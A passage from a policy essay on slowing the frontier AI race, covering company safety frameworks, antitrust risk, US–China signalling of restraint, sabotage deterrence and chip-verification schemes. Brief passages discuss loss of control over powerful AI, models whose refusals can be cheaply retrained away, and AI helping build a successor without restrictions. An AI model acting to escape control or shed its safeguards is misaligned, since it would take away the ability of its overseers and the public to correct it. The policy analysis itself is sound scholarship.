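Google, by contrast, agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons, according to Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement, resigned over it. Because Google's models were available on those terms, Anthropic's refusal probably hurt Anthropic more than it limited the military. Still, Anthropic kept its limits while its own government was directly punishing it, which is the hardest test of restraint any AI company has faced so far. If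 reports that it placed engineers with the National Security Agency are correct, the company was not refusing national security work in general.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for building dangerous models. It typically specifies a test, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must add if the answer is yes. Some of these requirements at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic depend on what competitors do, but the terms differ between companies.

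The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has done so and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend some measures for the whole industry and warn that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

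Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company to stop training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version in February 2026 dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under this version, Anthropic would delay only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also wrote a separate framework to comply with a California law, SB 53. He regards the two as one document for the law and another "for real".

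The usual defence of these clauses is that one company's caution achieves little once a careless rival has released the same capability. This is a good argument about misuse, because a terrorist needs only one unguarded model, but a poor one about losing control of AI, because each careless developer adds a new danger. If two projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent, nearly double the risk from one project alone.

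The clauses could in theory deter a race, much as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A company that cuts its safeguards can expect others to follow, so it gains no lasting advantage. But that works only if companies can see what safeguards their rivals use. Otherwise a rumour could lead several companies to relax their rules, although OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts and announce the change offers some protection.

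### Rivalry, antitrust and the White House accord

Competition became fiercer soon after Amodei's proposal. In October Meta released two models that Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier, and he again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the company planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Forlini argues that a slowdown depends on its least willing participant, so Meta's refusal could prevent one.

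That is too strong as a general rule, because in Gan's model even a company that slows down alone reduces the danger somewhat. Meta's refusal matters more now because Meta has caught up. Companies with a comfortable lead could slow down without being overtaken by a weaker rival that kept racing, but they have no such margin against an equal.

Companies that discuss a slowdown with each other also risk legal trouble. An agreement among competitors to restrict what they produce can break antitrust law even if they have good intentions. Amodei had therefore asked the US government for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Evan Miller, 2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal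 agreement, the Associated Press reported. Meta, which had rejected a slowdown, was not among the defendants.

The lawsuit also makes it risky for companies to use Osgood's diplomatic method of taking a small public step and inviting a rival to match it, because a plaintiff can present the exchange as evidence of collusion. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise a company to slow down quietly, if at all, which makes its rivals less likely to notice and reciprocate. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

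A government can avoid some of this difficulty by proposing the terms itself. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

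The accord has broader support than Amodei's proposal did, since it includes Meta and has the backing of a president who had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier. But its deadlines concern how companies check their work, and a company could meet them without delaying any model. How much they restrain companies will depend on whether the January standards let auditors stop a project or only report on it.

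### Do calls for a slowdown protect the leaders?

Anthropic was already ahead when Amodei called for a slower race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set the speed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies could afford expensive rules that would crush new ones. It also questions the evaluators' independence, citing personal and funding ties between METR and Anthropic, and a five-year, $1 billion contract that Anthropic gave another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture.

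Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes the plan's promise to admit evaluators from its limits on the pace of progress. Admitting evaluators costs Anthropic money and reduces its confidentiality and freedom, so the promise is a costly signal and deserves some belief. Limits on the pace of progress would also bind competitors, so a company might ask for them out of self-interest. The article also questions whether the world needs a global agreement to keep agents inside a badly configured test environment, when certified containment, fast incident reporting and legal liability might be enough.

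In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He describes a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. For example, OpenAI admitted evaluators after Anthropic did. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with federal rules, which would be odd positions for someone mainly trying to protect an incumbent.

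Self-interest explains why a leading company would call for common limits better than it explains why one would delay its own next model. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for a company that is about to sell shares and has a reputation for safety to maintain, so it doesn't show whether the company acted out of self-interest.

### Slowing down while containing China

Critics also see a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI that powerful. Beijing treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The New Indian Express draws on the model by Roussel and colleagues to argue that a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short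 of chips. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Chip controls help preserve that lead, and he supports all three chip bills now before Congress. His position is consistent as a plan for slowing down without China, but much less convincing as preparation for an agreement with China, because China would have to accept limits while it was behind and the United States was trying to keep it behind.

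In his third step, Amodei offers the missile agreements of the 1970s as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But as The New Indian Express objects, nobody can measure that speed from outside a data centre.

### Promises without a law

An old objection to voluntary restraint is that companies abandon it when it becomes expensive. Critics can cite the weaker framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make a promise to pace it hard to enforce. The programme's summary concludes that nothing will survive without legislation.

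Amodei largely agrees. He has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this is far too little and have a bill to ban superintelligence.

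Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that point, or why it would then stop. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer, including those in China, took part.

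## Proposals for making restraint credible

Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that it would keep Amodei's promise to stop if necessary. Governments can't be sure of each other's promises either, and more is at stake. Researchers have proposed ways for a state to convince a rival that it is holding back, to check that the rival is doing the same, or to get through the race safely if neither holds back. They have focused mostly on the rival's doubts and much less on voters and legislators at home.

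### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not engage in "trampling", which means using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. A government that expected to be trampled might attack American AI projects first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They define restraint as leaving such an advantage unused, so the United States could practise it while still developing AI at full speed.

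The reassurance doesn't have to be complete. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would abuse it. If Chinese leaders put the chance of each at 50 percent, they would see a 12.5 percent risk of being trampled. American measures that lowered only the chance of abuse, to 20 percent, would reduce the overall risk to 5 percent. That might be enough to make war look like the worse option.

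Patell and Guest use Quek's classification of costly signals, which depends on when the sender pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does later behaviour matter? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a broken promise costs anything | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
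| Sunk cost | Now | No | Research to make AI systems obey rules against attacking other states |
| Instalment cost | Later, often repeatedly | No | A commitment to fund that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, good behaviour recovers the cost | AI chips placed in a country that could seize them after an American attack |

Their model shows why two of these signals fail. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive attack by China would inflict a loss of 30 on either. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avert the attack. The aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the attack and go on to dominate. China therefore can't infer restraint from a sunk cost, because an aggressive government would accept any that a restrained one would. Instalment costs have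 the same weakness.

Tying hands can work because a government is penalized only if it breaks its word. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by taking advantage of its rival, a penalty of 40 still leaves it 60 ahead. Once the penalty reaches 100, it has nothing to gain, and Beijing no longer needs to know whether the government it faces is aggressive. Reducible costs could have the same effect, with the government risking property instead of its reputation.

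### Why a large lead weakens a promise

A penalty that deters a government today may not deter it once it has powerful AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the United States put assets worth 1 percent of its annual output at risk and its economy then grew tenfold, the same assets would be worth only 0.1 percent of its output. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a dominant country might not need those deals.

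Intentions can also change. A signal is evidence of what the current president wants, but the next president may want something different, and so may the current one once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because it gives a rival fresh evidence of American leaders' intentions.

Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. They cite a more hopeful 2025 survey experiment by Takei, but earlier experiments on broken promises of restraint had different results. A hawkish public seems the least likely to enforce such a promise, which is a problem for the whole approach because leaders lose almost nothing by breaking promises that voters don't care about.

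Legislators might care more than the public about a broken promise of restraint. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force, so that a surprise attack would break a law as well as a promise. The wording would matter, because an AI-enabled attack might involve no troops and last only hours. One earlier bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. Patell and Guest also suggest tightening the rules for covert action, because the president can sometimes limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders. They list several bills to strengthen Congress's war powers that it has considered since 2014, none of which it passed.

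### Taking away the option of attack

A stronger kind of assurance would make an attack impossible or very difficult. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American AI systems might refuse to help design weapons for a disarming first strike, even if the president ordered them to.

Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's internal parameters can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals. The rival would also need to know that there was no second, secret model without the restriction. Even a model that refused reliably could make scientific discoveries that lead to weapons, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Developers could try to pass the restriction on to every future generation, but the same technique could also make bad goals permanent.

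Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only after detecting an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, though these restrain individuals rather than the state. Both sides would have reasons to fool the shield's attack detector. A simpler lock, which disables a missile when it enters certain territory, only needs to detect the missile's location.

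The chips in the table are an example of escrow, in which a third party holds property that the owner loses by breaking a commitment. Chips suit this purpose because the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them remotely. However, a government strong enough to overpower China might also be able to take the chips back by force. In another version, a first strike would automatically cut power to American military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

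Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such limits today. For the near future, they suggest a package of weaker steps: writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of caution about using force, and telling more members of Congress about secret AI weapons. They warn that new rules for such weapons could backfire by making the weapons seem nearly ready.

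### Staying out of the race, or threatening to sabotage it

Katzke and Futerman would avoid the problem by not building superintelligence at all. Besides war and loss of control, they warn that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give its controllers enormous power over their own country, so a secret crash programme to defend democracy could end it. They distinguish the race for superintelligence from the general contest for technological advantage, so a president could stay out of that race and still compete with China in chips, robots and ordinary AI.

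In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. They expect that if one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that the fear of sabotage should keep everyone from trying. The sabotage could range from quietly spoiling a training run to the physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure that Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

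RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. He also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to attack first.

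Mazarr proposes that the two countries improve their intelligence about each other's AI projects, avoid falling decisively behind, prepare their societies for AI-related disasters, and promise not to attack each other's projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could seize control. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, that expectation is less reliable than it was.

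*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises survival. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mueller had earlier observed, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a country can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. But he considers backup systems and better ways of identifying attackers good investments under almost any strategy, because they threaten nobody.

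In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a report from the Washington research centre CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" to mean fewer military commitments abroad. They think nuclear weapons protect the United States well enough that it can tolerate a China that is strong in AI. Washington could then rely less on punitive trade measures and spend more on AI at home, with lighter regulation. This might calm relations with Beijing, but it could also speed up AI development.

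### Checking an agreement

None of the measures that Patell and Guest describe would show that China was holding back too. To show that, the two countries would need an agreement that each could verify. It would probably limit computing power, because chips are easier to monitor than research ideas.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide chip monitoring into tracking new chips, policing known data centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

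*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could identify and count the chips inside a known data centre, then compare the electricity those chips should use with the meter reading. If an operator declares 10,000 chips that should draw 10 megawatts and the meter shows 12, inspectors should look for another 2,000 chips.

Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. It would also allow limits on the connections between chips, to help inspectors tell whether the chips are answering users or training a large model. If inspectors still couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)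 proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, rather than monitoring every chip separately.

Inspectors could start work now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include taking hardware apart and watching constantly for deception, are not yet feasible. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are a small step in that direction, though they don't answer to any foreign government.

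In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend combining six sources of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think any of these could eventually verify compliance by itself. For now, a determined cheat could probably get around the technical ones, and nobody knows how well the human ones would work if the cheat's accomplices were loyal.

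Several weak checks can together make detection likely. If each of the six independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed 88 percent of the time. In the earlier repeated game, leaders would then need to put a weight of only 0.53 on the next round, compared with 0.5 under perfect detection. The real chance of detection would be lower because the checks aren't fully independent. A government that can frighten potential whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview.

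Hidden chips are the biggest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located the data centres holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced many more to a company without finding the building. About 1.12 million are attributable to China but not to a particular owner. These chips may not be hidden, but they could fill more than 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each, and satellite detection becomes unreliable below roughly that size.

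Research is even harder to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The analysis found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to work out about half of those methods. No known technique could find every group of eight chips in the world. But proving that an idea works at full scale takes far more computing power, which is easier to detect.

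Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research, many of which focus on people. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier, which is few enough to interview. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum for their families. He guesses that a ban would cut research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and hide than people.

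### Would China cheat?

The strongest objection to an agreement is that it would bind only the United States. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that American courts would enforce the rules against American companies while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies ignored them. China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing attack. They want the United States to deny China as much of the technology as possible and develop AI as fast as it can.

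Sceptics of arms control cite past German and Soviet violations. More recently, Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly disguised the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

Verification is meant to let the United States check China's compliance for itself, without relying on Chinese courts. Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can judge a model's purpose by counting inventory, but a limit on the size of training runs wouldn't require anyone to judge purpose. Their own strategy also depends on controlling hardware, including chips that have already left the factory. If Washington could control chips well enough to keep them out of Chinese hands, it would have much of the information needed to police an agreement.

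Secret work also has to be large enough to matter. A few hundred hidden chips could produce useful ideas but not a frontier model. If American developers were six months ahead when a pause began, they would have some time to react to a larger breach, though in Gan's model that margin shrinks as the pause goes on. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Mueller, think AI as a whole is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because checking military uses would expose too many economic secrets. They suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies could instead require military AI to carry distinct hardware or markings, which would make later limits easier to check.

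These replies work better for large training runs than for research, where Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism seems largely justified. Their best historical point is that after the First World War, other governments knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and did too little about it. A hawkish public could help with enforcement, because it would press its leader to respond to a breach, and a rival that knows this has more reason to comply. But it would also demand a response to false alarms, so officials would need a way to settle doubtful cases quickly, perhaps through the new incident channel.

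### Defending restraint to a hawkish public

| Design | Does it need Congress? | Can it work quietly? | Can a president claim strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public vow not to trample rivals | No | No | Only from a position of clear superiority |
| Tighter limits on war powers | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Chips held abroad | Probably | No | No |
| Verified ban on superintelligence | Yes, for a treaty or a binding law | Only during early talks | Yes, if China accepts inspectors |
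| Threat of sabotage | Notice to some members for covert action | The sabotage can, but not the threat | Yes |
| RAND's rideout | Yes, for money | Partly | Yes |
| CSIS's fewer commitments abroad | Mainly for spending | No | Yes, as economic strength |
| Tracking chips | Yes, to bind companies | No | Yes, as a crackdown on smuggling |

The rideout strategy would be the easiest to defend. A president could describe it as protecting American industry from attack, and few hawks oppose that. But it is easy to defend partly because it doesn't require the United States to give up anything in the race. CSIS's proposal has a similar advantage with voters who are tired of foreign wars, though hawks would object to its relaxed view of Chinese AI.

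Threatening to sabotage a Chinese project would also sound tough. But under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the president would have to accept that China might sabotage American projects too. After an attack on an American data centre, a hawkish public would demand retaliation, and the exchange could escalate. The arrangement would be more stable if both governments kept such attacks secret, but neither would be deterred by a threat it didn't know about.

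Patell and Guest's vow needs no vote, and they offer a president a reasonable defence of it, which is that it aims to spare Americans a war, not to do China a favour. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. A hawk could make this case more convincingly than a dove. The stronger measures are much harder to defend politically. Opponents could easily attack a plan to put American chips where a foreign government could destroy them while Congress is trying to keep chips out of Chinese hands.

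A verified ban would restrain both countries most but be the hardest to get approved. A treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, and without a treaty Washington would still need a law to bind private companies. The president would also have to defend letting foreign inspectors into American data centres. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll much preferred safety standards to a ban, so it might be wiser to present the limit as a safety standard that China must also meet. Katzke and Futerman's warning about domestic power could appeal to conservatives who, like Bannon, already distrust technology companies.

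Tracking chips is the most promising place to start, because hawks want it for their own reasons. Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to stop smuggling, but the same technology could later help verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues also argue on commercial grounds that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket export bans. Beijing would be unlikely to trust a tracking system that Washington designed alone, so China would eventually need a say in how it works.

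A Chinese leader doesn't need 67 senators to ratify a treaty, but would still have to justify foreign inspectors to the party and the military. Quek and Johnston's experiment suggests that inspectors from an international body would probably be easier to justify than American ones, especially after American threats.
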